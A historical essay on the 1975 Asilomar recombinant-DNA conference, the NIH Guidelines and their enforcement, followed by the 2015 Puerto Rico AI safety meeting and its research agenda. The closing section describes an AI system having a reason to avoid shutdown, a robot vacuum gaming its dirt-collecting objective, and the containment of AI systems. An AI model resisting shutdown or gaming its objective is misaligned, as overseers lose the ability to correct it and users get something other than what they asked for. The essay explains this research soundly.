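# AI safety statements by scientists and the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

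## The 1975 Asilomar conference and the rules it proposed

Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have published a series of warnings about the dangers of their field. Most are consensus statements, short texts that a group of experts agrees on and signs publicly. Some follow a precedent from molecular biology. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules for research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Sixteen months later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, required the researchers it funded to follow stricter rules of the same kind.

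To judge whether such a statement changed anything, it helps to ask whether it named a specific act, whether a body with power over the people concerned made it a rule, whether those people visibly changed their conduct, and whether they would have done so anyway. For recombinant DNA, the documents of 1973 to 1976 cover the first two questions in some detail.

### Recombinant DNA and the tumour-virus fear

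To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two kinds of cell with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that pieces from the two sources join when mixed. One piece is the vector, the part that a cell will copy, which is usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that replicates by itself inside a bacterium). The biologist then puts the joined molecule into a host cell, which passes the foreign gene to its descendants as it divides. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, researchers had by then moved genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the standard laboratory bacterium.

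The worry arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast history from the Science History Institute, traces the worry to the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg. His group had joined bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Her teacher, the virologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm, because SV40 causes cancer in hamsters. If a gut bacterium carried the virus's genes and passed from person to person, cancer might spread like an infection. Berg took the call badly, but he then consulted friends and colleagues, could not convince himself that there was no risk, and stopped the experiment in December 1971.

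Nobody had evidence that such an accident could happen, and there were decent reasons to doubt it. The bacterium would have to escape the laboratory and survive among wild competitors, and its foreign DNA would then have to do some harm. NIH later illustrated the competition with a hypothetical organism that makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. At one generation an hour, it would fall to one in a million in about eight days. But a gene for antibiotic resistance or for digesting a new nutrient can help its carrier to thrive. Nobody knew whether animal genes would work inside a bacterium, either. The first hint that genes from anything more complex than bacteria might do so came from yeast.

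### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory. Then Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler method, which Boyer described in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Most of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in the letter of new kinds of viruses with unpredictable activity. They asked for a study committee, which could recommend "specific actions or guidelines" if it saw the need, but they did not ask anyone to stop any research.

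The Academy formed the committee and put Berg in charge. By then, as Time's *Doomsday* reported, some of the scientists who were requesting plasmids wanted them for the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July. Eleven people signed, among them Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

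- **Type 1:** building new self-replicating plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lack it, or that combine resistances to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already exist in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking all or part of the DNA of a tumour virus, or of any other animal virus, to DNA that replicates by itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

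The committee asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid. Many animal cells share sequences with tumour viruses, but the committee did not think this was reason enough to stop such experiments.

The committee proposed a moratorium, an agreed and temporary halt to a defined kind of work, until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. It also asked the NIH director to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that their proposals rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". NIH had its advisory committee in place by 7 October 1974. Many scientists protested against the halt, but the National Library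 of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed.

The letter is short but precise enough that a biologist who read it in July 1974 could tell whether a planned experiment fell under Type 1 or Type 2.

### The meeting of 24–27 February 1975

Berg organised the conference with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter. NIH counted 150 people, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 press representatives and 4 lawyers. They had to decide whether the moratorium should end and, if so, how the work could continue safely.

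The mood was lighter than the occasion suggests. Alex Capron, who attended, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that scientists queued at a payphone during breaks to tell colleagues at home about the advances they had just heard about. The organisers included science in the programme partly because they expected a discussion of risks alone to bore the participants, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

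The lawyers gave the scientists a more practical reason to agree. Capron recalled them saying that if researchers did not take the lead in being careful, others who knew less about the field and cared less for it would step in. Grace lists the risks of legal liability and future legislation among the factors that seemed to matter. Both caution and an interest in governing themselves gave the scientists reason to agree, and it is hard to say how much of the agreement each explains.

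The participants voted on a draft from the organisers. Agreement was broad, but Grace names three eminent opponents: Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. The organisers then revised the draft in response to the votes and written comments, and a committee of the Academy approved the revised text on 20 May 1975.

The organisers explicitly excluded military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of human beings from discussion, although both had troubled people for years. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro at Harvard had isolated a single gene from a bacterium, then called a press conference to denounce their own work because they foresaw abuses, including eugenics. Other critics worried about reproductive freedom and how genetics might affect social norms.

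The organisers probably excluded war and eugenics because Berg's committee had asked for a meeting on biohazards. Molecular biologists could also claim to know how to contain bacteria in a laboratory, but they had no special authority on those subjects. The narrow agenda made a technical agreement possible but left no one responsible for the social questions. NIH's environmental statement the following year did have separate headings for "long-range implications" and "possible deliberate misuse".

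### Containment to match the estimated risk

The participants decided that most of the work could resume if it took place under containment, meaning measures that keep an organism from escaping. Physical containment depends on the laboratory, while biological containment depends on a host or vector that cannot survive outside it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out two principles in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

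No one could prove an experiment safe, and the participants disagreed about how dangerous each line of research was. The graded scale got the meeting past this difficulty because doubt about an experiment could raise the precautions without forbidding the work. Estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so the organisers wanted protection to start high and be adjusted as knowledge grew.

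The conference proposed four levels of containment, for experiments of minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Minimal-risk work called for ordinary clinical laboratory precautions, such as not eating or smoking at the bench. High-risk work called for an isolated facility with air locks and showers. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature counted as minimal risk. Work with random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds called for moderate containment and a weakened host, because such DNA was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people.

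Berg and colleagues expected the weakened hosts to add the most safety. During the meeting, participants realised that geneticists could construct bacteria and vectors that would barely multiply outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They agreed to share these bacteria and vectors freely with all interested investigators. Some experiments were still too dangerous to attempt with the safeguards available in 1975: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture whose products could do harm.

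The conference could not enforce its proposals. Its organisers could only urge individual scientists to use them as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes.

### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The NIH advisory committee met in San Francisco immediately after the conference and proposed that NIH use the conference's recommendations until more specific rules were ready. NIH accepted. The committee's first full draft, of July 1975, drew many letters, most of them from critics who found it too lax. In December, the committee voted item by item on three competing versions and sent the result to the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, who took it to a public meeting in February 1976. He issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) noted that the conference's recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

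In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, Singer (1977) explained how the new system worked for *E. coli*, the host in most experiments. Each permitted experiment had a physical containment level, P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, EK1 to EK3. Researchers had to meet both, so that if one barrier failed, the other would still be in place.

| Level | What it meant in practice |
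|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches; standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for procedures that throw up a considerable spray |
| P3 | A laboratory apart from public areas, with air flowing inwards; gloves; all work with open vessels inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area with air locks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air |
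| EK1 | The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, which does not usually settle in the human bowel, with existing plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened host or vector, with laboratory tests to show that its genes very rarely survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

In a "shotgun" experiment with monkey DNA, the researcher cuts up all the animal's DNA, puts the fragments into *E. coli*, and searches the resulting colonies for the gene of interest. The other fragments are unknown and may include a dormant virus or a gene that would act in the human body. The 1975 conference asked for moderate containment and a weakened host for this experiment. The Guidelines required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice the experiment could be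 done only under P4 with EK2.

The researcher therefore first needed access to one of the few existing P4 facilities. There she left all her street clothes, including underwear, in an outer room and changed into laboratory clothing. She handled the bacteria only inside a sealed cabinet. She either sterilised material before removing it from the cabinet or took it out in a closed container through a decontamination chamber. She showered every time she left the facility. She also had to replace her usual strain of *E. coli* with a certified one, such as χ1776, and use an approved plasmid.

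The rules relaxed these conditions as a researcher learned more about what she was handling. Once she had isolated the colony she wanted, characterised it rigorously and gathered enough evidence that it carried no harmful genes, she could continue at P2 and EK1, in something close to a normal laboratory. She could also start under looser conditions by purifying the DNA beforehand. In Singer's example, a shotgun experiment with bird DNA required P3 and EK2, but a researcher who began with a harmless fragment that was at least 99 per cent pure could drop one step on either scale.

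NIH banned some experiments at any combination of containment levels. It kept the conference's three prohibitions in substance, though its committee could grant exceptions to the 10-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society. It also banned making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species, giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally if this could compromise treatment, and deliberately releasing organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment.

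These rules bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but not companies that spent their own money. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments, state the containment they would use, and certify that the facilities existed. NIH reviewers then checked the applicants' assessment of the hazards and containment as part of the ordinary scientific review.

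## How the 1976 guidelines changed laboratory practice

### Compliance with the 1974 moratorium

The eleven signatories of the July 1974 letter could not check whether other laboratories observed the moratorium it called for. The evidence that they did is what scientists later reported and the absence of any known breach. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists observed the moratorium universally, but both had helped bring it about and so were not impartial. Cook-Deegan, who had less at stake, also knew of no violation when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission.

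A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent its signatories a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to molecular biologists around the world. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Curtiss pledged to stop his Type 1 experiments and not to start any of Type 2. Johnson recalled in an article on genetic engineering that his own organisation had halted its work until after the 1975 conference.

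Even an angry response to the letter suggests that scientists were checking their plans against it. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, had studied plasmids for years. The version of the letter in *Nature* was missing a word and seemed to ban his research. He wrote at once to complain, and wished the Americans had expressed themselves "less pompously".

A scientist may have broken the halt in secret, but would have gained little, since publishing the result would have exposed the experiment. The field was also fairly close-knit. Most of the researchers worked in public institutions, and Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports Berg's remark that this made it easier for them to get together and speak up. The halt also lasted only about seven months, and a review was promised from the start. Cook-Deegan thought that scientists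 would accept a temporary halt much more readily than a permanent limit.

Voluntary restraint weakened with time. In the spring of 1976, the conference's recommendations were still only interim rules, and Fredrickson, the NIH director, came under pressure to delay the full Guidelines because federal law seemed to require an environmental impact statement first. He refused because, as he explained in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the agreements of 1975 "were losing their hold on the scientists" and some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

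### Grants, committees and certificates

The NIH Guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them through its grants. It sent copies to more than 25,000 grant holders, and it could suspend, end or attach conditions to the funding of anyone who broke the rules. Most of the instructions used the word "should", though NIH changed some to "shall" after the public meeting of February 1976.

Several people had to agree before an experiment could go ahead. The university filed a memorandum of agreement with NIH, and its own biosafety committee examined the laboratory. The scientist in charge supervised the staff's safety practices and had to report any problem in writing to the committee and to NIH's new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities. Changes to a project already under way needed NIH's prior approval.

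The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which had drafted the Guidelines, reviewed new plasmids and weakened bacteria. It could recommend a plasmid, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. The committee met four times a year, while laboratories in the same field were competing day by day. The Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, which handled the paperwork, described itself as "desperately understaffed". Scientists were partly responsible for the delays. Fredrickson wrote that they had rejected nearly all local control because they did not want colleagues at their own universities to second-guess their experiments, and then found that everything had to go through NIH headquarters in Bethesda.

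The wait for certification delayed experiments. By January 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA. William Rutter, who headed the biochemistry department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), later testified that his colleagues had postponed experiments until they could use a better plasmid.

The rules also changed the laboratories themselves. Before the conference, biologists commonly handled viruses on open tables and sucked up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the pipette for protection. Many had come from chemistry or physics and had little training with microbes. Grace reports that they shocked more experienced microbiologists with their habits, and that the conference forced them to learn about safety. Afterward, many participants urged their universities' leaders to provide the secure facilities their research now required.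 Researchers whose experiments fell into the strictest class had been dismayed that they would have to find a place in one of the few high-containment laboratories.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the NIH committee that developed the Guidelines, but he openly called the dangers "imaginary". He wanted approval for a laboratory at the second-highest level of physical containment, but its ventilation was not good enough. To hurry Harvard's biosafety committee, he gave it the impression that the delay was holding up his NIH grants. Then the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments.

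NIH froze Thomas's funding for recombinant DNA research for five months while it investigated. Harvard and NIH both concluded that his laboratory had complied with the rules throughout, and that the problem was documents NIH had not received. His staff also told investigators that he had followed the Guidelines. Thomas thought the rules were pointless, so his compliance is stronger evidence that they constrained scientists than compliance by someone who believed in them would be.

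### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

The first real breach of the guidelines arose from a competition in early 1977 among groups at UCSF, Harvard and the City of Hope hospital in California to clone the gene for insulin. The UCSF group worked with the rat gene, and no one had yet cloned any gene from a mammal.

Everybody there wanted to use the plasmid pBR322, which two researchers in Herbert Boyer's UCSF laboratory had designed. It carries one gene for resistance to penicillin and another for resistance to tetracycline. Inserting foreign DNA into the tetracycline-resistance gene disables that gene. Bacteria that have taken up the plasmid survive penicillin, but those whose plasmid contains the foreign DNA don't grow in tetracycline, so a researcher can tell which colonies to keep. The designers also expected pBR322 to spread less readily between bacteria than earlier plasmids.

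The RAC gave pBR322 provisional approval at its meeting of 15–17 January and asked for more data. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich did not know that approval was different from certification, and he started work. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

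On 4 February, the group learned that the NIH director had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones but continued to grow and analyse the ones they had until at least 3 March. By then Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, had heard the same thing in person from the head of NIH's Office of Recombinant DNA Activities. Rutter called DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. According to Rutter's later testimony, the two men decided that the team should destroy the clones and that no formal disclosure was needed. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, he cloned the gene again, and Rutter and Goodman announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

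*Science* published the story on 30 September. A few weeks later, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the California researchers had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. It also reported the California researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake.

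In 1995, a federal district court rejected much of that account. The University of California was suing the drug company Eli Lilly over the university's patent on the gene, and Lilly argued that the university had hidden where its data came from. The judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the Guidelines by continuing after 4 February, and that they had kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones. He also found that the DNA sequences they published as the product of pMB9 had come from pBR322.

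For this last finding the court relied on Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival group at Harvard. Copying a gene in this way produces fragments that begin and end at more or less random points. Gilbert compared Ullrich's notes on the pBR322 clones with the published sequences and found that three of the published fragments began and ended exactly where three of the earlier pBR322 fragments had. One match might have been luck, but he did not expect a second experiment to reproduce the other two. The judge also cited Goodman's notes of a call on 15 March 1977 to Genentech, a new biotechnology company. The notes include the words "Lay low. Not approved." The university appealed, and the higher court had not yet ruled when Cook-Deegan wrote his account. He treated the breach as inadvertent at first and harmless throughout.

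Tests at the University of Washington showed in May 1977 that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and NIH certified the plasmid on 7 July. Cook-Deegan judged pBR322 safer than the plasmid Ullrich had used to repeat the experiment.

The episode is good evidence that the rules influenced behaviour, because the group waited months for a certificate, then threw away the first clones of a mammalian gene and repeated the work with a worse tool. There is little evidence that the rules were enforced. NIH's deputy director knew of the violation in March, but the official in charge of the rules apparently learned of it in September, from the journalist. The university and NIH investigated and the Senate held hearings, but NIH took no further action.

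### Martin Cline and the loss of a grant

NIH was tougher three years later. Martin Cline, who headed the blood-disease division at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited disorders of haemoglobin by putting working genes into patients' own blood-forming cells. In May 1979, he asked UCLA's committee on human subjects for permission to try this in people with sickle cell disease.

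The university's biosafety committee also had to review Cline's plan if it used recombinant DNA, under a rule meant to keep bacteria from escaping. To avoid this second review, he proposed cutting the joined DNA back into fragments before giving it to patients. Cook-Deegan points out that this arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work, because cells tend to take up such fragments in long repeated runs.

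In July 1980, with UCLA's committee still undecided after more than a year, Cline treated two young women with thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. He took cells from each patient, exposed them to the new gene, irradiated some of her bone marrow to make room, and returned the cells to her body. The Israeli hospital's committee had asked whether his proposal came under the NIH Guidelines and had approved a version that did not, but he used recombinant DNA after all. While he was abroad or shortly afterwards, UCLA's committee turned down his original plan because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

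Rumours spread among blood specialists and reached NIH, which wrote to UCLA in September. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. An NIH committee spent months on the case, asked Cline and the university three times for more information, and reported in May 1981 that he had violated both the Guidelines and the federal regulations on human subjects.

*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a ruling by the Departmental Appeals Board, which heard disputes over federal health grants, describes the penalties NIH imposed on Cline. NIH withheld $162,283, the funding for the remaining years of one grant. It required Cline to get its advance approval for any new research on human subjects and any recombinant DNA project covered by the Guidelines. It also sent its report on his conduct to the NIH institutes that funded him and to the reviewers of his future applications. Cline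 resigned as head of his division at UCLA. He appealed the loss of the grant, and the board upheld NIH's decision.

The ruling shows how far a funder's power can reach. The grant that Cline lost was for gene transfer in mice, and his application had proposed neither human experiments nor recombinant DNA. NIH could therefore punish misconduct in one project by cutting funding for another. Cline had paid for the experiments abroad largely with non-federal money that UCLA administered, but the Guidelines still applied because by 1980 they covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work.

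Cline's treatment of his patients was the more serious offence, and he might well have lost the grant for that alone. Cook-Deegan counted his case and UCSF's as the only known violations, but Curd's *Commentary on "…Let No One Split Asunder"* names another scientist, Ian Kennedy, who was found to have broken the Guidelines. These are few violations for such a competitive field, but they include only the ones that became known. A journalist uncovered the UCSF violation and Cline's came out through gossip, so NIH's routine paperwork may have missed others.

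### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

NIH had no such power over companies it did not fund. It consulted industry before issuing the Guidelines and asked companies to comply voluntarily. Grace concluded that they did. The evidence is weaker than for universities, because companies filed no grant applications and had no duty to report. They also had a reason to keep their plans private, because NIH had limited ability to protect trade secrets submitted to the RAC.

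Genentech, which as a company was exempt from the rules, was the first to produce and patent human insulin from recombinant DNA, ahead of the university groups. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes its success to its different goals and strategy, and the insulin race does not show that lighter rules decided the outcome.

In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the Guidelines to all federal and private research. An interagency committee met that autumn, and the other federal agencies that funded research readily agreed to apply the Guidelines to their own grants. The committee also looked for a way to cover private laboratories under existing law, but concluded that Congress would have to pass a new statute.

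Congress seemed likely to pass a law regulating recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson counted twelve bills in the 1977–78 session, the first in February 1977. That month he invited leading scientists to NIH and had them read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Two weeks later, protesters disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences with songs and a banner that quoted Hitler. Scientists who had paid little attention to Congress now lobbied it hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology.

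None of the bills became law. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons besides the lobbying. The RAC was operating and took on members who were not scientists, experts increasingly agreed that an accidental epidemic was improbable, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. He also thinks timing may have mattered. If the UCSF violation had become public when it happened, in the spring of 1977, Congress might have stopped trusting scientists to police themselves. By the time *Science* reported it, enthusiasm for legislation was already cooling.

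Some local governments acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted recombinant DNA research there and lifted the ban in early 1977 after a bitter debate. It then placed the research under a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. Several other local governments passed moratoria, and Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York held hearings. Unlike NIH's conditions, a city ordinance can bind a laboratory regardless of who funds it. Fredrickson dreaded a patchwork of local rules and called the "Balkanization" of the research one of the gravest threats of the period.

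The government partly closed the gap without a new law. When NIH issued its revised Guidelines at the end of 1978, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, directed regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private companies.

### How the rules came to be relaxed

The Guidelines began with strict protections, as the organisers of the 1975 conference had wanted, but NIH was slow to relax them. Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months of their publication, yet they barely changed for two and a half years. NIH had written a long, detailed code with no procedure for amending it. British officials, by contrast, had set minimum rules and left the rest to develop case by case.

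The main scientific question was whether *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain, could become capable of causing an epidemic. Anderson and his colleague William Smith presented part of the answer at the 1975 conference. They had tested whether K-12 passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria and found the risk to be low. One of the conference's working groups had made similar calculations. But few participants were experts on infectious disease, and the debate moved too fast for the group to absorb these findings. Fredrickson later regretted that molecular biologists had written the rules with so little help from people who studied infections.

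In June 1977, NIH convened specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new evidence on the bacteria and plasmids in use. They concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 becoming a dangerous pathogen. Other researchers had meanwhile shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the laboratory's products look less novel.

Direct tests of the danger were harder to arrange because some of the experiments that could settle the question were ones people feared. NIH planned one, the Rowe–Martin risk assessment study, and opponents sued to block it in May 1977. The court let it proceed in March 1978, after finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the possible consequences. The environmental group Friends of the Earth also sued, seeking to stop all recombinant DNA research.

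The RAC had finished a revised text by September 1977. It then went through a two-day hearing, further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, a review by Califano's staff, another hearing and 170 letters of comment. The new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments that the experts now considered harmless, reduced the containment for others, returned more responsibility to universities, and at last included a procedure for continuous revision. In return, the RAC had to accept more public members, whom the Secretary rather than the NIH director would appoint.

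Further relaxations followed, and in 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. By then scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The safeguards probably contributed little to this record. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed, and that the feared hazards seem to have barely existed.

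### The four questions, answered for 1975

This history shows whether there was a specific act, a binding rule and a visible change in conduct, and what would have happened anyway. The same four questions apply to the later statements on AI.

The scientists of 1974 and 1975 named specific acts. Curtiss could say which of his experiments he was giving up because the 1974 letter had defined them, and Anderson could tell that a missing word had changed what the letter covered. The 1975 conference then assigned precautions to kinds of experiment. NIH made the definitions and precautions so much more exact that a dispute at UCSF could depend on the name of a plasmid and the date of a certificate.

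NIH also had the power to enforce the rules. On their own, the scientists achieved a seven-month halt and an agreement that was weakening a year later. The lasting changes, such as the wait for certified plasmids and the official review of each laboratory, came from NIH, as did the penalties for Cline. But the scientists' influence is hard to separate completely from NIH's, because molecular biologists asked NIH to set up the committee, sat on it, and gave it a draft to work from. The agency making the rules already paid for most of their research and was willing to listen to them.

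The change in biologists' conduct is well documented. They abandoned experiments in 1974, asked for new laboratories in 1975, and in 1977 destroyed a valuable clone because it was in the wrong plasmid. The evidence is strongest for research under NIH grants, where investigators examined notebooks and interviewed staff, and weakest for companies.

Whether all this would have happened anyway is a matter of judgement. Public alarm might eventually have produced rules, and the lawyers at the conference expected the government to step in, but much of that alarm began with the scientists' own warnings. In their 1973 letter, the scientists did not ask anyone to stop, and some researchers went on preparing for the tumour-virus experiment. In 1974 they called for a halt to named experiments, and no one is known to have done them before the conference met. The 1974 letter was very probably the reason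 researchers held off, at least for those seven months. The stricter practice after 1976 would have been unlikely without NIH.

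## The 2015 Puerto Rico meeting and its research agenda

Forty years after the 1975 conference, a meeting of AI researchers led to the first of their recent collective statements. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, invited them to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. An open letter, a research agenda and about $7 million in grants followed. The AI researchers asked for more research of a particular kind without asking anyone to give up any work, unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, who had asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments.

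### Who came and what divided them

The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people. The academics included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Attendees from companies included DeepMind's three founders, whose company Google had bought a year earlier, Google's general counsel, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. The biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* also list about a dozen people from the few organisations then studying catastrophic risks from AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of the rest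 of the group were economists, lawyers and philosophers.

Companies helped plan the meeting. DeepMind's founders sat on the organising committee with Google's director of research and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired a 2008–09 AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI.

The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not share one another's remarks without permission. The institute said this would let people talk more candidly. It did not publicise the meeting until it was over, according to the forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. Paul Berg, by contrast, thought journalists had helped the 1975 conference succeed because they kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists", as Grace reports.

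Because of the secrecy, most of the public evidence about the participants' disagreements comes from the programme and from what some of them wrote later. One session covered how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Most of the AI researchers present guessed that it would happen before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*, while some experts thought it was centuries away. Another session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion would be a rapid form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It might end in superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AAAI panel had been sceptical of the idea. The panel for the Puerto Rico session included Shane Legg of DeepMind, a company that was trying to build very general AI, and Eliezer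 Yudkowsky of MIRI, an institute that feared the result.

### A letter that asked for research

Shortly after the meeting, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter said that AI research was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should work on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading researchers in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), as well as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

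The letter attracted such a broad range of signatories partly because it contained no request to stop, delay or report anything. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign it without changing any project there.

The detail was in an accompanying research agenda, which Tegmark and two others wrote with input from the participants. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), covers the economy, law and ethics before computer science. Even on the most contentious subjects it poses questions, such as whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban could work in practice. In the summer of 2015 the institute went further in a separate open letter, which called for a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons.

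The agenda sorted the technical problems under four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. An AI system is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the environment in which it will work, and because it may keep learning. Ideally, a system that rewrites itself would also prove that its new version is as reliable as the old one. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the accuracy of another system much like itself. Russell and colleagues did not know whether there was a way around this.

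A correct proof shows only that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. Validity is the problem of ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted. For example, if an engineer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The engineer should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove in advance that ψ are the right requirements, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check them against.

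Security covers deliberate manipulation by unauthorized people. For the long term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also proposed research on defending against the AI system itself, by building "containers" for systems that might do harm in a less controlled setting. If a general-purpose container proved too difficult, designers could develop a system and its container together, using the weaknesses of one to inform the design of the other. The biologists of 1975 also wanted containment designed into each experiment, but they specified which experiments needed which level of containment, while the AI agenda included no comparable classification.

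Control is the ability of people to intervene once a system is running. A near-term example is a self-driving car handing the wheel back to its driver, and the long-term example is switching a system off. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist when people try to deactivate or change it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes work on designing such systems as feasible.

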